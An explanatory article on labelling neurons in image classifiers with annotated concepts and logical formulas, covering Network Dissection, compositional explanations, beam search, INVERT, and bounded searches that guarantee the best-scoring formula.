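# Explaining neurons in vision and language models with logical combinations of concepts

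## What does it mean to explain a neuron with labelled concepts?

A neural network that classifies images passes each picture through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, small functions that each compute one output from the previous layer's outputs. Training sets the weights of these functions, and an engineer can read every weight and still not know which pictures make a given neuron fire. Here, explaining a neuron means describing the inputs that make it fire in terms a person can check.

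*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the task by comparing each neuron with a long list of annotated concepts, such as "tree" or "airplane", and labelling it with the one that fitted best. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced the single label with a logical formula of labels, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Other researchers have since described neurons in free text. The three free-text methods compared in *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) all need a second opaque model to match images with words, whereas labels and formulas need only annotated images and counting.

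### Neurons and activation maps

In outline, a neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight and adds up the products. It then applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron "fires" when the result is high. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes every neuron of InceptionV1, an image classifier, as a weighted sum followed by a ReLU.

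In convolutional layers, the usual building block of image classifiers, a neuron's weights form a small filter that slides across the picture. The weights stay the same at every position, and the neuron produces a whole grid of numbers, called its activation map. A high value in the top left corner means that the filter detected its pattern in that part of the picture. By convention, the whole grid belongs to one neuron, although an engineer would call it a channel. Researchers also use the word "unit", which appears in numbered examples such as "unit 106". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses it for both a single neuron and a single channel.

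The grids get coarser with depth. Mu and Andreas studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the layer's 512 neurons produces a map of only 7 by 7 values. Human annotations follow the outlines of objects pixel by pixel, so the map must be enlarged to the size of the picture before the two can be compared. The standard method is bilinear upsampling, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest grid values, with more weight on the closer ones. The result is a smooth blob that cannot trace a chair leg, so some of the mismatch between a neuron and a label must come from the coarse grid rather than from what the neuron has learned.

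### The probing dataset

The labels come from a probing dataset, a set of annotated inputs used to examine the network but not to train it. Bau and colleagues built theirs, called Broden ("Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset"), by combining five existing image collections. These supplied labels for scenes, objects, object parts, materials and textures, and software added one of eleven colour names to every pixel. The team merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and dropped any label with fewer than ten sample images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended account of the same method, gives the total as 1,197 classes.

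One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on the left front leg of a cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Most labels mark an outlined region of the image, but a scene label such as "kitchen" covers the full image. A scene label has 38 sample images on average, while a colour label has 59,250.

Mu and Andreas used the part of Broden that comes from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. It has 1,105 atomic concepts, or single labels, in four categories: scene, object, part and colour. Each concept has a mask for every image, which is a yes/no map of the pixels that marks where the concept is present.

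The procedure can only use labels from Broden, so if a neuron fires on a nameable pattern that Broden lacks, the procedure returns the nearest label available. For one neuron in AlexNet, an older image classifier, human annotators wrote "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk".

### From activations to a label

Bau and colleagues go through these steps for each neuron:

1. Run the trained network on every image in the probing dataset and store the neuron's activation maps.
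2. Find the threshold T that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images, or P(activation > T) = 0.005. Every neuron gets a threshold of its own.
3. Enlarge the maps to image size and mark the pixels where the value exceeds T. The marked pixels are the neuron's mask.
4. Compare this mask with the mask of every concept.
5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest score.

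The score is intersection over union, or IoU. With M for the neuron's mask and C for the mask of a concept,

IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|

The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both masks, and the denominator counts those that lie in at least one. Identical masks score 1, and masks that don't overlap score 0. The counts cover the whole dataset, so a neuron has one score per concept, not one per image. Bau and colleagues leave out images with no labels in the concept's category, because their five source collections did not all annotate the same categories.

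Suppose a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels. The concept "water" covers 3,000 pixels, and 600 of these lie inside the mask. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 600 = 3,400 pixels, so the IoU is 600/3,400, or about 0.18. The concept "river" covers 400 pixels, of which 200 lie inside the mask, so the union is 1,200 pixels and the IoU is about 0.17. The neuron is labelled "water" because that concept has the slightly higher score. Two kinds of error lower the IoU. For "water", these are the 400 pixels where the neuron fires without water and the 2,400 pixels of water where it doesn't fire, which lower the score much more.

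In practice, IoU scores tend to be low, partly because the threshold makes every mask cover about 0.5% of the positions in the dataset, whatever the neuron does. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels, even a neuron that fires only on that concept can reach an IoU of only about 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, because its mask can cover only about a tenth of the concept. The threshold also discards the lower 99.5% of the neuron's activity, so the label describes only the inputs that excite the neuron most. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the top 1% instead, and uses a segmentation model (a network that outlines objects) rather than human annotators to mark the concepts.

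Every neuron has a highest-scoring label, even if it doesn't fire on anything people could name. The 2017 procedure therefore counts a neuron as a detector for its concept, and so as interpretable, only if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This cutoff is a convention, and according to Bau and colleagues, changing it affects how many neurons pass but not how the networks rank.

The 0.04 threshold is also lenient, since two masks of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best examples shown in *Network Dissection* reach an IoU of at most 30%. But a label with a low IoU can still be useful. In the 2020 study, unit 150 of a scene classifier matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. The researchers then took photographs from another dataset and labelled each one an airplane if the neuron's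 peak activation passed a fixed value. Although the neuron traced airplane outlines poorly, this crude rule distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

Human raters' judgements of the labels are similarly mixed. Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 images that most activated an AlexNet neuron, with the active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the regions. For neurons in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written phrases. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because the colours and textures in Broden seldom captured what those neurons respond to. This test is lenient because, as Kopf and colleagues point out, the most activating images show only the extreme end of a neuron's behaviour.

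One could try to explain any weighted mixture of neurons, so the choice to study single neurons needs a reason. Bau and colleagues tested this choice by rotating a layer of AlexNet, so that each new output was a random mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer can undo it exactly, yet the number of distinct concepts that matched some output fell by 80%. This is good evidence that the layer's neurons are privileged directions, at least for concepts in Broden, but it may not hold for other networks and other tests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the inputs that most excited random mixtures formed coherent patterns about as often as the inputs that most excited trained neurons.

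A label describes when a neuron fires, not what the network does with the signal, and the 2023 critique rightly makes this distinction. Researchers can study how the network uses a neuron by switching it off. In the scene classifier from the 2020 study, the four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four set to zero, the network's accuracy at separating ski resorts from other scenes dropped from 81.4% to 64.0%. IoU could not have shown this effect, because it only measures how closely a neuron's firing matches a label.

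### Polysemantic neurons

The procedure assumes that a neuron has one meaning, but many neurons do not. Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated inputs. Their standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was responding to some subtle feature that these inputs share, they generated images that excite the neuron. The images showed the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing that linked the cats to the cars. A neuron that fires for dog heads facing left and for dog heads facing right is not polysemantic, because the two inputs are related by both being dog heads.

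The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, so that different features share neurons. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in one layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars, with windows on top and wheels below. The next layer has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still recover both signals, and the network uses one fewer neuron. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats superposition as a way to divide a layer's fixed number of dimensions among its features. In a small model that can be solved exactly, features share dimensions only where giving any of them slightly more capacity would reduce the training error by the same amount.

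Another possible cause, besides scarcity, is that a layer holds its features in perfectly separate directions that run at an angle to the neurons, so each neuron responds partly to several of them. Chance alone may also be enough. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can make features share one neuron even when there are more neurons than features. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained network.

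### Two ways for one label to fail

Whatever the cause, a single label can be too narrow to describe a neuron. Unit 106 in the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas examined gets the label "bullring". It fires on bullrings, but also on volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, though not on football fields. The neuron is hardly polysemantic, since sports grounds are obviously alike, but Broden has no label for sports grounds in general, so the procedure has to pick one kind. The cat-and-car neuron would also get too narrow a label, in its case because it responds to unrelated things. Bau and colleagues knew that a neuron might pass the cutoff for several concepts, but they used only the top-ranked one in their analysis.

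Mu and Andreas note that a neuron may respond reliably to dogs without being specialised for dogs. A label can also be too broad, covering things that the neuron does not respond to. Unit 483 in the same network, for example, fires on water that is not blue. The label "water" is true of this neuron but misleading, because it implies that the neuron also fires on blue water, such as in swimming pools.

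Unit 483 needs both repairs, and the invented neuron from above shows how much they can raise the IoU. Its best single label in the list was "water", with an IoU of 0.18. If no pixel carries both "water" and "river", then "water OR river" covers 3,400 pixels, 800 of them inside the neuron's mask, and the IoU rises to 800/3,600, or 0.22. If 2,400 of the 3,400 pixels are also blue and the neuron fires on none of these, then "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" leaves 1,000 pixels, still with 800 inside the mask, and the IoU rises to 800/1,200, or 0.67.

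Mu and Andreas keep the masks and the IoU of Network Dissection but allow any formula that joins atomic concepts with AND, OR and NOT, up to a maximum length N, where N counts the concepts in the formula. At N = 1, the method is the same as Network Dissection. With 1,105 concepts, there are already 609,960 pairs to join with OR, not counting formulas that use AND, NOT or a third concept. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which extends only the best few formulas found so far, one concept at a time.

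## How is a logical formula found for a neuron?

A search for formulas first needs a definition of what counts as one. Mu and Andreas give an inductive definition, which builds longer formulas out of shorter ones:

1. Every atomic concept, such as "water", is a formula.
2. If A and B are formulas, then "A AND B", "A OR B" and "NOT A" are formulas too.

The second rule also applies to its own results, so formulas can grow without limit. For example, it can combine "water" and "river" into "water OR river", then extend that to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The mask of a formula is computed pixel by pixel from the masks of its parts. "A AND B" is true at pixels in both masks, "A OR B" at pixels in at least one, and "NOT A" at pixels outside the mask of A.

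With M for the neuron's mask and L for the mask of a formula, the aim is to find

the formula of length at most N with the highest IoU(M, L).

Mu and Andreas point out that this task is a form of inductive program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that reproduces a set of examples. Here the examples are pixels, each labeled by whether the neuron fires there, and the program is the formula. Raising the maximum formula length N can never lower the best attainable score, because every shorter formula remains available.

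Even an unlimited N would not guarantee a perfect score, because a formula can distinguish pixels only by their labels. If a neuron fires on the left half of a table and every pixel of the table has the same labels, "table" and "brown", no formula can mark the left half alone.

### How each operator changes the score

The definition allows NOT anywhere, but the search uses it in the combination AND NOT. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, list the usual operators as OR, AND and AND NOT. All three mark only pixels that lie inside at least one of the two masks they join. NOT on its own marks every pixel outside its mask, which makes it nearly useless here. For example, if 90% of all pixels are not blue, "NOT blue" covers all of them, and its IoU with a neuron that fires on 0.5% of pixels cannot exceed 0.005/0.9, or about 0.006.

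Call a pixel that the formula covers a hit if the neuron fires there and a miss if it doesn't. The union of the two masks consists of the neuron's whole mask plus the misses, so

IoU = hits / (size of the neuron's mask + misses)

OR enlarges a formula's mask, so it can add hits and misses but never remove them. AND keeps only the pixels that the formula's mask shares with a second mask, while AND NOT deletes those shared pixels, so both can only remove hits and misses.

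Suppose a formula has *h* hits and a union of *u* pixels, so its IoU is *h*/*u*. Joining another concept with OR adds *a* hits and *b* misses, which changes the IoU to (*h* + *a*)/(*u* + *b*). The IoU rises exactly when *a*/*b*, the ratio of new hits to new misses, is higher than the current IoU. AND and AND NOT remove hits and misses, so they raise the IoU if the ratio of lost hits to lost misses is lower than the current IoU.

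IoU scores are usually low, so adding a concept with OR can easily improve a formula's score. At an IoU of 0.05, the score rises if the concept adds more than one pixel where the neuron is active for every 20 where it is inactive. A formula can therefore include a concept through OR even if the neuron is inactive on most of that concept's pixels.

### Beam search

Mu and Andreas explain the 512 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a large collection of photographs sorted by scene. They chose scene recognition because Network Dissection had already shown that single labels describe neurons in such networks reasonably well. Their vision code extends an existing implementation of Network Dissection. They left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW for future work. For language models, they added an operator that groups words of similar meaning.

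By the counting rule of La Rosa and Gilpin, 1,105 concepts and three operators give about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, although the rule counts "A OR B" and "B OR A" separately. Each one would need a comparison of masks across the whole dataset. Beam search examines a tiny part of this space. For one neuron it works as follows, where B is the number of formulas kept, called the beam size:

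1. Compute the IoU of every single label, as in Network Dissection, and keep the best B. Mu and Andreas set B to 10.
2. Join each formula in the beam to each concept in the full list, once with OR, once with AND and once with AND NOT.
3. Compute the IoU of all the new formulas and keep the best B of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formulas have N concepts.
5. Return the formula with the highest IoU.

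With a beam size of 10, each round after the first produces about 33,000 candidates (10 × 3 × 1,104), so a search up to length 10 computes roughly 300,000 scores per neuron. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) estimates that the search takes at least (N − 1) × B times as long as Network Dissection, or 90 times as long when the maximum length N and the beam size B are both 10.

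The best formula can have fewer concepts than the maximum the search allows. For unit 30, which responds to porches, a search up to length 10 found a best formula with six concepts. It joins "balcony interior", "dinette home" and "control tower indoor" with OR, and excludes "door", "curtain" and "armchair".

Keeping several formulas matters because the best short formula is not always the start of the best long one. Unit 5 fires on images of debris, for which there was no exact label. Its best single label is "shelf", with an IoU of 0.033, but its best formula of length 3 is "(slum OR toilet) OR pantry", with an IoU of 0.062. A search that kept only the top formula would have had to build on "shelf". The same thing can happen later in the search. For unit 29, which responds to house fronts, the best formula of length 3 is "(house OR porch) OR town house", but the best of length 10 begins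 with "house AND NOT building facade".

The beam size differs between papers. La Rosa and Gilpin use 5 and credit that value to the 2023 work of La Rosa and colleagues, who say they follow the set-up of Mu and Andreas, where the beam size is 10. A beam of 5 discards formulas that a beam of 10 would extend, so scores from the two settings are not strictly comparable. Neither setting guarantees finding the best formula within the length limit, which requires the more elaborate search of La Rosa and Gilpin.

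### A worked example

An invented example with a few pixels shows the steps behind the formula for unit 483, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Suppose a neuron fires on 10 pixels. "Water" covers 12 pixels, and the neuron fires on 6 of them. "River" covers 5 other pixels, and the neuron fires on 3 of them. "Blue" covers the 6 water pixels where the neuron does not fire, plus 2 pixels that are neither water nor river, where it also does not fire.

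| Formula | Pixels covered | Hits | Misses | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0/18 = 0 |
| river | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| water | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6/16 = 0.375 |
| water OR river | 17 | 9 | 8 | 9/18 = 0.5 |
| water AND NOT blue | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 11 | 9 | 2 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| (water AND NOT blue) OR river | 11 | 9 | 2 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

"Blue" is useless on its own as a label for this neuron, but it produces the biggest improvement in the second round because deleting the blue pixels removes six misses and no hits. Step 2 therefore uses the full list of concepts, not only those that scored well alone. The final score stays below 1 because the neuron does not fire on two river pixels and fires on one pixel that is neither water nor river.

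The last two formulas have the same score but differ on blue rivers. According to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the neuron does not fire on them, but according to "(water AND NOT blue) OR river", it does. No river pixel in the example is blue, so the two masks are identical and the data give no reason to prefer either formula. A search with a beam of 1 would find only the second, starting from "water" and extending it to "water AND NOT blue" before adding "river". A beam of 10 would find both, and the program would have to break the tie by an arbitrary rule.

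More data could break the tie between the two formulas. If we add four blue river pixels on which the neuron does not fire, the first formula still scores 0.75, but the second has four more misses and drops to 9/16, or 0.56. If the neuron fires on all four instead, the first formula drops to 0.56 and the second rises to 13/16, or 0.81.

Such ties occur with real neurons too. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a beam search that returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This seems to mean that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such scenes. Some dining rooms do contain flowers, so the data support the exclusion only for flowers. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and applies the exclusion only to flowers. This wording is more cautious because it doesn't suggest that anyone tested ball pits in dining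 rooms. Taken literally, though, it implies that the neuron would fire on a ball pit in a dining room, which is also untested. A formula can be safely interpreted only for combinations of concepts that the probing dataset contains.

### Formulas that the search cannot build

The inductive definition allows joining any two formulas, however long, but the search always joins a formula to a single concept. It can build "((A OR B) AND C) AND NOT D" but not "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)".

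This restriction prevents the search from finding the right formula for some polysemantic neurons. For example, a neuron that fires on red cars and on white houses should be described as "(car AND red) OR (house AND white)", but the result is wrong whichever concept the search adds last. If that concept is "white", adding "OR white" makes the formula cover everything white, "AND white" excludes the red cars, and "AND NOT white" excludes the white houses. The same problem arises with the other three concepts. The closest the search can get is something like "(house AND white) OR car", which includes cars of every colour. Increasing N or B doesn't help, unless the labels in the dataset happen to make another formula cover the same pixels.

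La Rosa and Gilpin list this one-at-a-time construction as a standard assumption of the field, along with the assumption that all the concepts in a formula are distinct. Some of the formulas published in 2020 repeat a concept, however. For example, the length-10 formula for unit 3, which responds to screens and stages, contains "AND NOT ceiling" twice. The first occurrence removes the ceilings of auditoriums and cinemas. The search then adds "lecture room" with OR, which adds whole images, including their ceilings, and the second "AND NOT ceiling" removes those ceilings.

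The second removal makes the first unnecessary because it deletes every ceiling, including those of the auditoriums. Without the first removal, the formula would have nine concepts and the same mask. But the search can only add to the end of a formula, so it cannot delete a step that has become redundant. The length of a formula is therefore an imperfect measure of how complicated the neuron's behaviour is.

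### Anchors and INVERT

Logical explanations of neural networks existed before 2020. Anchors, a method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018, explains a single prediction. It looks for features whose presence is enough that the model tends to give the same answer for similar inputs. If a classifier calls a photo a kitchen, the anchor might be "stove AND sink".

Mu and Andreas contrast their method with anchors in two ways. An anchor holds only near one input, whereas their formula describes a neuron's behaviour over an entire dataset. Anchors also combine features only with AND, which can only narrow a description. That suits a single prediction, but describing a neuron that fires on either towers or bridges requires OR.

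*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which is closer to the 2020 method. Of the six methods that Kopf and colleagues compare, only these two produce formulas. Both use AND, OR, NOT and beam search, but INVERT's concepts are labels for whole images, such as "this image shows a truck", rather than masks. INVERT reduces a neuron's activation map to one number per image, normally the average, so it also works for neurons without a map, including those in vision transformers, which are not convolutional.

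With one number per image there are no areas to compare, so Bykov and colleagues replace IoU with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This can be defined without the curve. Take every pair made up of one image where the formula is true and one where it is false. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the neuron's output is higher for the image where the formula is true:

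AUC = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

Suppose a neuron outputs 5 and 3 for two images of trucks and 4, 2 and 1 for three other images. The truck image has the higher output in five of the six pairs, all except 3 against 4, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A neuron that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1, and one that ranks them at random scores about 0.5. The score needs no threshold, so it reflects weak activations as well as strong ones. However, INVERT does not measure where in the image a neuron fires. If trucks always appear on roads, a neuron that fires on the truck and a neuron that fires on the road can get the same score.

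AUC also does not penalize a formula for covering too few images. A formula that is true of only a few can score close to 1 even if the neuron responds just as strongly to many others. Bykov and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum share of images that a formula must cover. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covers 0.3% of the images and has an AUC of 0.96. With the minimum at 1%, INVERT returns a formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, which covers 1.6% and has an AUC of 0.82. IoU needs no such setting, because a formula that misses most of the neuron's firing gets a low score.

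Image labels take much less work to collect than pixel masks, so adding a concept is easy. In one test, Bykov and colleagues put Chinese watermarks on 50 images and Latin ones on another 50, and added the images to the labelled dataset. A neuron whose best label had been "African chameleon" then matched "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Logical operations are also faster on a single yes-or-no label per image than on masks, and INVERT took less time than the 2020 method in the team's comparison on 2,048 neurons of an object detector.

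The team tested accuracy on output neurons, whose correct label is known because each stands for one class. In three image classifiers, INVERT identified the right class for 73% to 87% of these neurons and Network Dissection for about 19%. This comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because it needs an activation map and precise outlines. A classifier's output neurons have no map, and the team had only masks drawn from rectangular boxes. In two segmentation networks, whose outputs do have a value at every pixel, the methods scored almost the same, with 98.8% and 95.1% in one and 95.2% each in the other. The test also covered only single classes, so it shows little about whether either method finds the right formula.

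The last addition is a significance test, because Bykov and colleagues worry that the low IoU scores typical of Network Dissection could be due to chance. AUC is equivalent to the statistic in the Mann–Whitney U test, a standard way of checking whether two groups of numbers differ, so each formula comes with a p-value. In their example, a deliberately poor label for a neuron has a p-value of 0.35 and fails the test, whereas INVERT's labels for the same neuron all have p-values below 0.005.

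The test can reject a guessed label, but a formula chosen by the search passes it much more easily. The p-value is calculated as if the formula had been fixed in advance, but beam search picks the formula from thousands because it scores well on the same images. Some formula would probably look significant even for a neuron with random outputs. A stricter check would be to choose the formula using one set of images and test it on another.

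## Does the search find the best formula?

Beam search keeps the highest-scoring short formulas, but a low-scoring short formula can be the start of the best long one. In an invented example, a neuron fires on 4 pixels. Concepts A and B each cover 20 pixels and overlap only on those 4. Concept C covers 3 of the 4, plus 3 pixels outside A and B.

| Formula | Pixels covered | Hits | Misses | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
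| A (or B) | 20 | 4 | 16 | 4/20 = 0.2 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| C AND A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| A AND B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4/4 = 1 |

With a beam size of one, the search keeps only C, the best single label, and reaches 0.75 by adding either A or B. It never scores "A AND B" because it dropped both concepts in the first round. Adding a third concept doesn't help. Only OR could recover the missing fourth pixel, and "OR B" would also add 16 misses.

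A beam of two would solve this case, since it would keep A or B alongside C. But a beam of ten also fails if ten concepts resemble C, and Broden has over a thousand concepts. For unit 56 of a ResNet-18, La Rosa and Gilpin found that the best formula of length 3 is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051. Beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045. It must have dropped "table OR chair" in the second round, presumably because that formula also covers tables and chairs in other kinds of rooms.

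### The size of the search space

The only sure way to avoid such mistakes is to rule out every other formula, and there are a great many. With V concepts and q operators, the number of formulas with exactly k different concepts is

q^(k − 1) × V × (V − 1) × … × (V − k + 1)

and the total is the sum of this for every k from 1 to the maximum length N. With 1,105 concepts and three operators, triples make up nearly all of the 12 billion formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that scoring them all takes 2.8 × 10^14 operations. Even this looks low, because it multiplies the number of formulas by the positions in a single image, and the masks extend over a whole dataset.

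The full Broden dataset, with 1,198 concepts by their count, has about 15 billion formulas up to length 3. Plain beam search took about 0.11 seconds per formula in their experiments. At that speed, an exhaustive search would need some 54 years for one neuron. (They give 400 million hours, but at the 0.005 seconds per formula that they assume, their own counting rule leads to about 21,000 hours.)

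### A faster beam search

Most candidates are so poor that a rough estimate is enough to reject them. In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues built one called MMESH (Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic), because plain beam search was too slow for explaining several ranges of each neuron's activation. For every image, MMESH uses the size of each concept's mask, the number of hits, the concept's bounding box (the smallest rectangle around it), and the largest rectangle that fits inside the concept.

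MMESH uses these numbers to calculate an upper bound, which the true IoU cannot exceed. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels of an image. "Table" covers 300 pixels with 60 hits, and "lamp" covers 200 pixels with 50 hits. "Table OR lamp" can have at most 100 hits, because the neuron fires on only 100 pixels. If the two bounding boxes overlap by only 40 pixels, the formula covers at least 300 + 200 − 40 = 460 pixels. Its IoU on this image is then at most 100/460, or 0.22. Without the boxes, "lamp" might lie almost entirely inside "table", and the bound would be 100/300, or 0.33.

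MMESH adds up such counts over all images to get one bound per formula. The search computes exact scores in order of the bounds, highest first, and stops when the next bound is lower than the worst score in the beam. The remaining formulas could not have entered the beam, so the result is the same as without MMESH. In a test on 100 neurons, plain beam search computed an average of 39,656 exact scores per neuron. Bounds without the rectangles reduced this to 5,990, and the full version to 129. The time per neuron fell from over an hour to less than two minutes.

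MMESH finds the best formula among those the beam search considers. In the small case, the beam search never considers "A AND B", so MMESH cannot find it. La Rosa and colleagues left to future work the question of how far beam search falls short of the true optimum.

### A search that guarantees the best formula

La Rosa and Gilpin addressed this question in a November 2025 paper, which they revised in May 2026. Their search calculates bounds for each formula and for all the longer formulas that begin with it, so it can discard a short formula only when no extension of it could be the best.

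They start from the IoU written as hits divided by the size of the neuron's mask plus misses. They then split the hits and misses into those on pixels with exactly one label and those on pixels with several:

IoU = (single-label hits + multi-label hits) / (size of the neuron's mask + single-label misses + multi-label misses)

The split is useful because two concepts can't share a single-label pixel. For these pixels, the search can therefore calculate exact counts for a combination from the counts for its parts, without comparing masks. For multi-label pixels, it calculates a range, because the counts don't show how far two concepts overlap. In the table below, *a* is the number of multi-label hits that a formula has in one image, *b* is the number for the concept being added, and *m* is the number of multi-label pixels on which the neuron fires.

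| Operator | Single-label hits | Multi-label hits, at least | Multi-label hits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | sum of both | max(*a*, *b*) | min(*a* + *b*, *m*) |
| AND | 0 | max(*a* + *b* − *m*, 0) | min(*a*, *b*) |
| AND NOT | the formula's own | max(*a* − *b*, 0) | min(*a*, *m* − *b*) |

The same rules give the range for misses, with *m* now standing for the multi-label pixels where the neuron does not fire. The most hits combined with the fewest misses give an upper bound on the IoU, and the fewest hits with the most misses give a lower bound.

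For longer extensions, the search assumes the best case for the concepts not yet added. With OR, they add as many hits as any concepts have in each image, and no misses. With AND, they remove every miss but add no hits. With AND NOT, they add no hits and leave all single-label misses in place.

In the small case with N = 2, assume C is the only label on its three outside pixels. Extending C with AND gives at most 3 hits out of 4, or 0.75. Extending it with OR keeps the three misses, so the bound is 4/7, or 0.57, and AND NOT does no better. Extending A with AND could keep all four hits and remove all 16 misses, so its upper bound is 1. The search therefore extends A before C, even though C alone scores higher.

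The full procedure is a best-first search, which always continues with the most promising entry on its list:

1. Count the hits and misses of every concept.
2. Calculate bounds for each concept and its possible extensions, and put them on a list in order of their upper bounds.
3. Take the entry with the highest upper bound. If the bound comes from totals over the whole dataset, recalculate it image by image and put the entry back.
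4. If the entry stands for a formula that can still grow, extend it with every concept and operator, and add the results to the list with their bounds.
5. If it stands for a finished formula, compute its exact IoU and use the result to tighten the bounds of entries that share parts with it.
6. Whenever a higher lower bound turns up, delete every entry whose upper bound is below it. Continue until the list is empty.

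To save time, step 3 uses two kinds of bound, one calculated from totals across images and the other image by image. Totals are quicker to combine but give looser bounds. For example, suppose one concept has ten hits in the first image and none in the second, and another concept has the reverse. The bound from totals is ten hits for their AND, but the image-by-image bound is zero.

The search is guaranteed to find a formula with the highest IoU because its upper bounds are never too low and its lower bounds are never too high. Every beginning of the best formula therefore has an upper bound at least as high as that formula's IoU, and the threshold for deletion, which comes from the lower bounds, cannot rise above that IoU. So the search never deletes the path to the best formula, and it scores that formula or one that ties with it before the list is empty.

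The proof makes the usual assumptions that concepts are distinct and that formulas are built by adding one concept at a time. It also assumes that no operator marks a pixel outside both of the masks it joins. The guarantee therefore covers only formulas that a beam search could have built, which excludes "(car AND red) OR (house AND white)".

### How often beam search falls short

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two searches on Broden for three networks trained on Places365, with formulas of up to three concepts and a beam of 5. The third column leaves out differences that are ties, where both formulas have the same concepts and IoU but a different structure. The IoU columns give means over the neurons for which the two searches disagreed.

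| Network | Different formula | Beam formula scores lower | Mean IoU, beam | Mean IoU, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | about 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | about 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | about 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The gains are small even for these neurons, and they average roughly 0.001 or less over a whole layer. Studies that report a layer's mean IoU at this length therefore lose almost nothing by using beam search. The high figure for DenseNet-161 is also weak evidence about interpretable neurons. La Rosa and Gilpin print the first nine disagreements in the DenseNet layer, and seven of those neurons score below the usual cutoff of 0.04 even with the optimal formula.

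The formula from beam search can differ from the optimal one much more in meaning than in score. In all three networks, most of the formulas that differ contain different concepts. For unit 30 of the ResNet-18, the porch neuron, beam search finds "(balcony interior OR control tower indoor) OR dinette home", with an IoU of 0.088. The optimal formula is "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", with an IoU of 0.100. It leaves out control towers, which have no obvious connection to porches.

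The problem from the small case is common among the printed examples. In 11 of the 27, the optimal formula has the form "(X OR Y) AND Z", such as "(wall OR ceiling) AND attic" for a DenseNet neuron. "Wall OR ceiling" is far too broad on its own, so beam search drops it before "AND attic" can narrow it down. For that neuron, beam search returned "(attic AND NOT floor) AND NOT bed", which approximates the attic's walls and ceiling by excluding the floor and bed.

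However, the best formula sometimes scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. For unit 45, which responds to houses, the optimal formula is "(house AND NOT garage outdoor) OR roof", with an IoU of 0.1633. Beam search found a formula that excludes "manufactured home" instead of "garage outdoor" and has an IoU of 0.1632. A difference this small could easily reverse with another set of images, so it isn't good evidence that the neuron avoids garages in particular. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest returning several formulas whose scores lie within a set distance of each other, although this would give the user more to read.

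### Exclusions that the data never test

Ties matter when one of the formulas contains a NOT that cannot be checked against the data, as in "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". "Ball pit" and "dining room" are both scene labels, and a picture normally has only one scene label, so no pixel in the dataset has both labels.

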